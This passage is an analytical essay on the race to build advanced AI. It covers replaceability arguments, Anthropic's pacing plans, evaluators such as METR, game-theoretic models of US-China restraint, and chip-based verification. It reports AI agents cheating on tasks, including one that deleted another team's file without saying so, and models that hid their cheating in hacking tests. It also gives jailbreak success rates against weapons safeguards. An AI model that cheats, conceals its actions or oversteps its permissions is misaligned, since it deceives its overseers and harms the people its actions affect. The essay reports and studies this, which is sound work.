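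Glover took this reasoning seriously, but he thought people who use it often leave out side effects, such as their influence on what others do. He was also wary of the related excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He imagined a hundred armed bandits raiding a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. A bandit who takes a whole bowl plainly harms its owner. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, none makes a difference any villager would notice, yet the whole village goes hungry. Thousands of people work at the leading AI companies, and most could truthfully say that their company would have built much the same model without them.

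The scientist's excuse that someone else would do the work anyway holds only if the replacement would be as good and as quick. Suppose a company releases each new model a month before its best rival could have. If rivals learn from every release and start their next model from there, six such releases bring the whole field forward by six months. Researchers also leave the company for its rivals and take what they know with them. And the company gives its rivals the same excuse. If three companies would each stop provided the other two did, each can truthfully say that the others are going ahead, and all three build something none of them wanted.

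A company can still do good if it is safer than its replacement. Suppose that a careless company would cause a disaster with probability *k* if it won the race, and a careful one with the lower probability *c*. If the careful company joins, it wins with probability *w*, but by speeding everyone up it adds *s* to the overall danger. Joining makes the world safer when

*w* × (*k* − *c*) > *s*

If *k* is 30 per cent, *c* is 20 per cent and the careful company has a one in three chance of winning, its joining the race removes about 3.3 percentage points of risk. If the extra hurry adds more risk than that, the world would have been safer without the company. Moving faster can raise the company's chance of winning, *w*, but it also raises the risk added by hurry, *s*. A careful winner removes less of the danger if losing companies can cause disasters too, as the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident suggests.

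In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (2026) writes that AI executives excuse themselves by saying they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. He isn't sure whether building superintelligence is right in those circumstances, but he is sure that anyone who takes on the job has an even greater duty to change them. This seems fair, because if a company's only defence is that others would do the same, it should want laws that stop everyone, including itself.

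### Spending a lead

A careful developer has to use its lead to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a comfortable lead over China would give the United States a margin for safety. If AI systems started to improve themselves very quickly, the leader could spend some extra months on alignment research without being overtaken. A lead of a month or two would leave almost no time for this.

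A developer with a six-month lead can delay for at most six months before its rival catches up. If the rival gains two months by copying the leader's published work and products, four are left. If the leader also wants to finish a month ahead, it has three. If the safety work takes ten months, the leader must either stop with less than a third of it done or let the rival pass. Theft of the model's weights could erase the whole lead in a day, which is why Aschenbrenner wanted the laboratories to improve their security drastically. A lead also allows less delay if research speeds up everywhere, because a follower working twice as fast does six months' work in three.

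A company's lead over its closest rival can also be much shorter than its country's lead. The American lead over China is around six months, but Anthropic's closest rivals are OpenAI and Google. If OpenAI is one month behind, Anthropic can pause for only one month before OpenAI overtakes it. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long critique on the forum LessWrong, expects Anthropic to be able to pause for less than a month. The American companies could use the full six months only if they all paused together, which a government could require but no single company could.

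The blogger Scott Alexander has defended a version of this strategy that he calls Plan C, and has argued against an alternative called "stop unilaterally, raise awareness" (SURA). Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA*. Under the plan, the companies that take alignment most seriously build as large a lead as they can. When AI is about to become extremely dangerous, they agree among themselves to pause and work on making one system safe. They release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

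*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply to Buterin, in which his first choice, ahead of Plan C, is a pause that includes every government. His second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. Plan C also needs those companies to agree to pause, but only after a period of racing that may have made them richer and more suspicious of one another. Alexander accepts that they might fail to agree. But executives may find it easier to agree once the danger is obvious.

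Even a leader with months to spare has to choose to use them for precautions. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader uses its whole lead this way because it has no other use for the time. A real company could also use the time to win customers or get further ahead. It would probably have to choose when its newest AI model was worth more than anything it had ever sold and the evidence of danger was still open to dispute.

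Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has a more basic objection, which he holds with "medium confidence". He compares Plan C with openly nationalistic calls for American dominance. The two differ greatly in tone, but in both, the good side accelerates to act before the bad side becomes dangerous. Since almost everyone thinks they are the good side, he asks what would happen if everyone followed this strategy. If four developers each race because they think they are the most careful, at least three are wrong, and the fourth has to race against them.

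### Anthropic's "race to the top"

Anthropic is the company most closely associated with this reasoning, although its chief executive describes the strategy differently. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that a "race to the top" means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market forces to spread them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. For example, he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few people have done this.

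If he is right, Anthropic could reduce danger without winning. Suppose its example led careless rivals to cut their risk of disaster from 30 to 27 per cent. In the calculation above, a rival wins two times in three, so this would lower the overall risk by another two percentage points. The evidence for such an effect is thin. Amodei is reporting his own company's influence, and CA23, who is mostly critical, grants only that Anthropic has "probably" improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

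Amodei admits that although a leading company can do more to raise other companies' safety standards, being ahead also speeds up the field. He adds that a company can still have some influence from behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, responds that Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race to superintelligence as well as to improve their safety, and that the company could set a good example from second place. To defend leading, Anthropic would have to show that the additional influence of first place outweighs the additional speed, and nobody has measured either.

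How much good a careful company can do also depends on how hard alignment is. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic looks excellent if competence and real concern are enough to solve alignment, and inadequate if the problem is much harder. In the formula, *c* might be 2 per cent in the first case and 29 per cent in the second. With *k* at 30 per cent, who won would matter a great deal in the first case and hardly at all in the second.

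Anthropic has also weakened its promise to pause training. Its 2023 safety policy committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, but the version it adopted in February 2026 no longer promises to stop alone while rivals continue. The company reasoned, in a form of the replaceability argument, that if it stopped and less careful developers did not, the world might end up less safe. But using a lead for safety work means slowing down while rivals continue, so a company that will slow down only when its rivals do can't be relied on to use its lead that way.

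### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reproduces his post and a reply from Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

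Hubinger replies that Anthropic could be the most careful company in the world and still not know how to make superintelligence safe. Amodei thinks it is possible to build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The resignation was also a small test of whether individual researchers are replaceable. Anthropic could presumably hire another pretraining researcher, so Coxon's departure may have made little difference to its next model. But his post got 170 million views, and within days Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis agreed with him. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that quitting while raising the alarm obviously works.

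Smith is less sure what Coxon caused. Several researchers had resigned with similar warnings since 2023, but none had attracted nearly as much attention. Coxon spoke soon after the Hugging Face incident and a famous mathematical result by AI, when the public may have been ready to listen. Amodei gives two other reasons for his change of mind, the Hugging Face incident and AI's growing ability to build its successors. So Coxon can't claim credit for the essay, but people whose work is replaceable may still do something useful by leaving publicly.

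### Amodei's plan to slow down

In his September essay, Amodei proposes three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

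In 2023 he saw little point in a pause, because models were then too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers have something to study. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

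In November, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and control of the overall pace of frontier AI development. For the speed limit, he suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which nobody could use a much more capable new model to improve future models. Anthropic will start by waiting 14 days. It also postponed the pretraining of its next model from November until at least January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company used the delay to move staff into security and monitoring, and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

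These are real costs for a company that had gone public weeks earlier, and they count against the suspicion that Anthropic never meant to slow down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa voiced that suspicion in June, when the company first suggested a coordinated pause. He told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". The 18,000 fixes suggest that Anthropic had something useful to do with the extra time, but also that it had been working at speed with a great many unrepaired problems. The Straits Times doesn't report how serious those problems were.

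Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that the 14-day waits could achieve little. He assumes that six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond Anthropic's control. If all work stopped during each wait, six waits would add 84 days, less than a quarter of the shorter delay that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add roughly 12 to 18 months. The true delay would be shorter in every case, because researchers could keep working with older models. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and says Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

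Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that even this much restraint is a mistake. He says the plan threatens both ways to win the AI race, which are reaching superintelligence first and supplying the open-weight models that the rest of the world builds on. China, he says, already leads in supplying these models, with three billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen in six months. Anyone can copy and change open-weight models, so they don't fit a system of inspections before release and owners who can withdraw a model if something goes wrong.

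Leavy is right that the plan would make it harder to release open models. But if the purpose of leading is to keep AI in careful hands, being able to withdraw a dangerous model is an advantage. His worry about superintelligence depends partly on how much of America's lead the waits would use up. One 14-day wait would use up about a thirteenth of a six-month lead, which America can easily spare. Six waits of 90 days could use up three times that lead. Amodei would keep export controls to slow China during the waits, and Mowshowitz agrees that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Still, waits as long as those Amodei recommends would require either that America have a much larger lead or that China wait too.

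Anthropic could also slow down on a trial basis. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that one leading company stop its capabilities research and move those staff to alignment and products, then resume if nobody follows. The company could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is far easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. If rivals ignored the pause for two months, the company would have lost up to two months' progress, but everyone would have learned something about whether rivals would go ahead regardless, which the argument from replaceability depends on. Irving thinks this is simpler than asking companies to promise to pause if others do, because companies that made that promise would have to judge ambiguous signs of what the others were doing.

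### The outside evaluators

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but says that all his proposals benefit Anthropic and that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf's sharpest criticism concerns the evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. Governments require banks to accept supervisors and can fine banks heavily. Karpf expects evaluators without that backing to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at the energy company Enron. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so evaluators who earn much less for similar work may soon want to join the company they are supposed to criticise.

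The first results are better than he feared, though they don't remove the problem. Staff from METR, the evaluator that also investigated the Hugging Face incident, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no payment, and that its team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. The team held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on performance, computing power and staffing.

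METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's main index of capability, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. That might mean Anthropic's older scores were too low, or that its models are less specialised in passing tests than other companies' models.

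Anthropic, the company that most wants to control the pace of frontier AI development, seems to have been advancing it at about double its old speed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of it to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent it from continuing over the next year. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers, so Anthropic may be making slower progress on messier work.

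METR drew its own conclusions about Anthropic's risk reports. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had written that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

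The evaluators have criticised Anthropic in public, which Arthur Andersen did not do to Enron, but readers have to take much of what they say on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. A careful leader has good reason to keep such secrets, since publishing them would shrink its lead, but a careless leader would give the same reason. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence, but it could not make the company publish that evidence or stop a training run.

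### Do some developers build safer AI?

If all developers' models behaved equally badly, it would matter little which company led. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results that allow a comparison. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test puts each model through 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

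| Developer | Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The seven lowest cheating rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models, so developers seem to differ. But rates also vary widely among Google's models. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Gemini 4 Neon, which was released six days later, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Neon. A buyer or a government therefore couldn't choose a particular level of safety just by choosing Google.

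The ranking also casts doubt on earlier judgments about which company is the careful one. Two days before the tracker appeared, CA23 wrote that Anthropic's models were "obviously" less misaligned in everyday ways than OpenAI's. On this test, Anthropic's best models cheated about five times as often as OpenAI's best. Yet OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face five months earlier. OpenAI may have learned from the incident, or its agents may do well only in Gray Swan's particular scenarios. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on hacking tasks in July, all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

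A low rate of cheating is worth having. An Anthropic study from August found that models which learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. But an agent that cheated in 0.8 per cent of a million tasks would still cheat 8,000 times. The cheating test also cannot show how a superintelligence would behave, or whether the company that built it would stop when it should.

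Gray Swan also tests how well models resist people who want help with weapons. Single attempts to get past the safeguards on chemical weapons succeed 1.4 per cent of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent of the time with Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who made 100 would have about a 76 per cent chance of succeeding at least once with Astra and would almost certainly succeed with Neon. Companies can ban people who keep trying, so the real chances should be lower. But whichever company leads, criminals can switch to a model with weaker safeguards, as some users in Anthropic's misuse cases did.

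The models that cheated most came from both American and Chinese companies. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, both American, cheated more than any of the open-weight models. The worst of those came from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai and the American company Nvidia. An American lead over China is a lead for whichever American company is in front. If that company were SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, "better us than them" would mean preferring a developer whose model cheated in half its runs to Chinese developers whose models cheated less.

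## Could an agreement replace the race?

Even the most careful company can slow down only so much before its rivals overtake it. If the United States and China slowed down together, neither would fall behind the other, which would disprove the premise that no safer alternative to racing would work. Supporters of racing usually reply that both governments would sign an agreement and then cheat. Whether they would cheat depends on what each government wants and how much it can find out about the other.

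### Two games

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing, no matter what the other does, so neither can believe the other's promise to hold back. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome and races only because it fears the other will.

Suppose a government gives mutual restraint a score of 4, racing alone 3, a mutual race 2 and holding back alone 1. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, its two choices are worth:

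- restraint: 4*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*) = 1 + 3*q*
- racing: 3*q* + 2 × (1 − *q*) = 2 + *q*

Restraint is better when *q* is more than 50 per cent. A government that is 60 per cent sure its rival will hold back expects 2.8 from restraint and 2.6 from racing. If it is only 40 per cent sure, it expects 2.2 from restraint and 2.4 from racing. Two governments that both wanted restraint would therefore race if each was only 40 per cent sure the other would hold back.

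A change in one score can turn this game into a prisoner's dilemma.

| Score for racing alone | How likely the rival's restraint must be before restraint pays |
|---|---|
| 3 | More than 50% |
| 3.5 | More than 67% |
| 3.9 | More than 91% |
| 4.1 | Restraint never pays |

If a government thinks racing alone is even slightly better than mutual restraint, racing is its better choice whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give both outcomes a final score of 3, which is exactly on the border between the two games. A small disagreement about how good victory would be can therefore lead people to opposite conclusions about whether an agreement would last.

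An agreement can also change the scores. If other countries responded to cheating with a trade embargo that lowered the cheater's score from 4.1 to 3.1, the game would be a trust dilemma again.

### Is AI a trust dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They accept the assumption that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, but argue that a government that cares most about survival should still prefer that nobody builds it, because of the serious risks of war, loss of control and tyranny at home.

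They illustrate this with scores of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. On these scores, restraint is the better choice if the chance that the rival holds back is more than one in nine. The threshold is this low because they chose to score racing alone only slightly above a mutual race. Someone who expected to win safely and gain a lot from it would score racing alone higher, which would raise the threshold.

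They also explain why a state might race even if it would rather not. Suppose the United States thinks it would have a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and that if it abstains, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one. If it considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control, it will build. If an agreement could bring the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 per cent, the United States would do better to hold back. Katzke and Futerman doubt that promises or penalties could achieve this, because no realistic penalty matters much to a state that thinks its survival is at stake. They rely on verification, meaning checks that the parties are keeping the agreement.

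Katzke and Futerman treat each state as one person, but leaders may benefit from outcomes that hurt their citizens. They count the concentration of power at home as a drawback of winning, which it would be for most citizens. For the president or general who held that power, it might be the main attraction. In the first example, a citizen might give racing alone a score of 3 while the president gives it 5. The country would then be in a trust dilemma and its president in a prisoner's dilemma. This objection is weaker if the main danger is that AI kills everyone, including the leaders.

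Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of this problem in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). An American governing party has to think about the next presidential election, so it may make short-term choices that harm the country in the long run.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon at RAND, also examines the choice. According to Roussel and colleagues, its model combines the two approaches. The model includes what states earn from AI before anyone reaches AGI, as well as their beliefs about AGI's costs and when it will arrive, all of which a table of four scores leaves out. These earnings make restraint harder, because a country that pauses loses income at once, even if AGI is decades away. Timing matters because a country that cheated might build AGI before anyone noticed if it were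 a year away, whereas the other side would have time to respond if it were 20 years away.

### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues built a model to find out when a selfish state would agree to a moratorium on superintelligence. Two of the seven researchers have a stake in the answer because they work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a public call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025. But the team published its formulas, so anyone can run the model with other numbers.

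Each of two states either races or pauses. A state that wins safely gets 1, and a state that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe gives both states −*C*. A racing state is faster, but if it wins, its AI causes a catastrophe 15 per cent of the time. A pausing state's AI is always safe. The number *σ* measures how uncertain the outcome is, and when it is higher, extra speed has less effect on who wins.

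Write *s* for the safety of a racing state's AI, here 0.85, and *B* for (1 − *s*) ÷ *σ*. For two equally capable states, pausing is the better reply to a pause when

*C* ≥ *W* ÷ (1 − *s*) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) ÷ 2 − 1

and the better reply to a race when

*C* ≥ *sW* ÷ (1 − *s*) × (e^*B* − 1) ÷ 2 − 1

These formulas give the following results:

| Winner's advantage *W* | Uncertainty *σ* | Both race if *C* is below | Trust dilemma if *C* is between | Both pause if *C* is above |
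|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 and 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 and 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 and 5.9 | 5.9 |

In the first row, victory is worth 1 and defeat 0. If a catastrophe is worth −1, both states race. If it is worth −5, they have a trust dilemma and could agree to pause if each trusted the other to do so. At −10, each would pause even if it knew its rival was racing. Self-interest therefore favours a moratorium when leaders think that losing control is much worse than losing the race, when the loser would still share some of the benefits, and when racing doesn't guarantee victory.

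Unequal states behave differently. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2, a little more than the 0.15 it would lose by being fully cautious. With *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1, once *C* exceeds about 1.4, the leader pauses whatever the follower does. The follower keeps racing until *C* reaches about 3.6, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. Above 3.6, both pause. In this example, two bitter rivals could reach a stable pause more easily if one were clearly ahead than if they were level.

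When both states "pause" in the model, one still wins the race, and its superintelligence is perfectly safe. The results therefore apply better to an agreement to go slowly than to one that stops development. Like Armstrong and colleagues' model, this model assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding the option of continuing with more emphasis on safety, which might be rational in some circumstances.

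They think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see superintelligence as dangerous. They cite President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the new government institutes for AI safety, and a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is safe and controllable. But President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The outcome in the model depends on how bad governments think a catastrophe would be, and American polls are little evidence of what Chinese leaders think.

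### How inspectors could check

In a trust dilemma, verification doesn't have to be perfect. In the first example, inspections that raised each side's confidence from 40 to 60 per cent would be enough to stop the race. Inspectors could build that confidence in stages.

Enforcing an agreement would start with the chips. A few factories, most of them in Taiwan, make nearly all the best AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Each factory could number every chip and enter it in an international register, and owners would have to report every sale. China's own chip factories would have to take part too. Finding the millions of chips already sold would be harder. If a register of ten million chips were 99 per cent complete, 100,000 would still be missing, as many as xAI's Colossus supercomputer had when it opened in 2024.

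Inspectors would then visit data centres and compare the chips there with the register. They wouldn't have to check every chip. If an operator had secretly moved one chip in 20 to another site, inspectors who checked 100 registered chips at random would have a 99.4 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. An operator who wanted to cheat would have a better chance of success by never registering the chips.

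The next task would be to find out what the chips were doing. A training run's size is measured by the number of calculations it takes, which depends on how many chips the developer uses, how fast they work and for how long. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, has a peak speed of about 10^15 calculations a second and might reach 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, a thousand of them would need 29 days for a run of 10^24 calculations, while 16 would need about five years.

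The same chips can be used to train a model or to answer customers' questions, so inspectors would need a way to tell which is happening. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the weights of the model they are working on. The developer would later hand over a record of the training, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to see whether the results matched the saved weights. Another method would be to limit the connections between groups of chips, because training a large model across many chips requires them to exchange far more data than answering questions does.

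Governments might not want inspectors to see so much. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare mainly because inspections that prove a state is complying can also make it less secure by revealing its secrets. An inspector who can examine a training run may be able to steal the method. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping military AI out of the data centres that inspectors visit. They also think governments would accept some leaks because preventing a race would be so valuable to them.

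Finally, inspectors and intelligence agencies would have to look for secret sites. A data centre with 100,000 H100s uses around 150 megawatts, about as much as a small city. Satellites can detect its power lines and the heat it gives off, and agencies can track who buys transformers and where leading researchers go. Employees might also talk, as a defector eventually did about the Soviet biological weapons programme. Four independent methods, each with a 40 per cent chance of finding a site within a year, would together have an 87 per cent chance. But a good hiding place might defeat several methods at once, so the true chance would be lower.

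### Why better algorithms weaken verification

A limit on chips works only while dangerous AI needs a lot of them. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by two-thirds every year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. A site with 1,200 chips uses less electricity than many large hospitals, so it would be hard to detect by satellite.

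A cheat could also use better algorithms to finish sooner. Suppose that agencies have a 10 per cent chance of finding a secret site each month. They would have a 72 per cent chance of finding it during a year-long project, but only a 34 per cent chance if the algorithms shortened the project to four months.

Katzke and Futerman concede that verification would become harder if algorithms improved substantially, or if developers could spread a training run over many sites. Governments could lower the agreement's limits every year, but the limits would eventually have to cover the computers of universities and ordinary businesses. Governments could instead restrict research into better algorithms, but this would be much harder to check, because a researcher can work out a new method on paper and test it on a few chips. AI systems that do research would make both problems worse. Limits on chips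 could therefore give governments some years to prepare, but couldn't control AI permanently on their own.

### Three proposals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is the strictest of three well-known proposals. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations, about a twentieth of the estimated figure for GPT-4, released in 2023. Owners would have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and keep it where inspectors could monitor it. People could keep using existing AI. To guard against better algorithms, the draft would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. The institute accepts that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

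*AI 2040: Plan A* shares its name with a plan that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research outlined in 2025. Greenblatt's Plan A is a strong international agreement that ends most of the racing and lets developers slow down for perhaps ten years, with heavy spending on safety and security. Companies would find this easier to accept than a ban, since they could keep developing and selling AI. But it would also be easier to break, because a government that left the agreement could switch its largest data centres to unrestricted training almost at once, starting from models already close to superintelligence.

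The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a global convention instead. Governments would agree in advance on a sign that AI had begun to improve itself very quickly. When that sign appeared, development would pause briefly while countries met to negotiate treaties. Governments that doubt superintelligence is possible could sign up now, because the promise would require nothing of them if they were right. But the meeting would come when the leading country had the most to gain by continuing development. The talks on the Baruch plan, which concerned only atomic energy, failed after about six months.

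| Proposal | When development slows | What a cheat could do | Greatest difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | At once | Train in secret, starting far from superintelligence | Persuading governments to give up frontier AI |
| Greenblatt's Plan A | At once, but without a full stop | Turn large, legal data centres to unrestricted training | Watching active laboratories closely |
| MacAskill's convention | When AI passes an agreed point | Deny that AI has passed it, or carry on during the talks | Writing treaties in very little time |

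MIRI's draft would leave the most time to detect cheating, so it is the best choice if superintelligence is both near and very dangerous. Greenblatt's plan makes more sense if researchers need capable models to learn how to align them. Governments could prepare for either plan, or for MacAskill's convention, by registering chips and testing inspection methods. Delegates to the convention would have little time to invent new ones, so they could safely agree only to limits that inspectors already knew how to check.

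### What governments and companies have agreed

Actual agreements are far more modest. In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and to hold regular talks about AI's risks and benefits. Their governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the leaders' three-day summit in Washington produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

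The White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, which could be misleading because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the Chinese government's statement calls the same talks an AI dialogue.

If AI agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese bank, a quick warning through the channel might persuade Beijing that Washington had not ordered an attack. But the two governments first have to agree on what counts as an incident. The Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, wrote that the November talks needed to settle which failures are serious, how quickly a government must report them, what information it must share, and what happens if it doesn't. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert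 Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

In a speech that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, while continuing to compete (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into its definition. "Minimum guardrails" could mean anything from shared tests to a vague promise, so it is too early to call this a limit on development. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026)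 still listed the next round of the two countries' AI dialogue as due in November. It proposed that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

The United States tightened its restrictions on AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw the new curbs as a test of improved US-China relations. The curbs may slow Chinese AI, but they also make Beijing more suspicious of American proposals for restraint. An agreement could address both concerns by letting China buy more chips if it allowed inspectors to see how it used them.

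On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed a separate, voluntary accord with their own government at the White House, committing them to internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI as the companies at the meeting, and reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments legally binding. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

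The accord could make individual companies more careful, especially if the auditors are independent and publish what they find. But it doesn't slow the race. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Earlier that month, Amodei had asked for both safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. A company that signed the accord can still lose customers to a faster rival, and audits of American companies won't reassure the Chinese government unless Chinese experts can check the results.

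## Is domination by a rival as bad as losing control of AI?

No agreement yet limits the race, so a government deciding whether to join it has to compare two dangers. Racing could make it less likely that a rival dominates the world, but it also makes it more likely that people lose control of AI. If *D* is how bad domination would be and *E* is how bad losing control would be, racing lowers the expected loss only when

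(fall in the chance of domination) × *D* > (rise in the chance of losing control) × *E*

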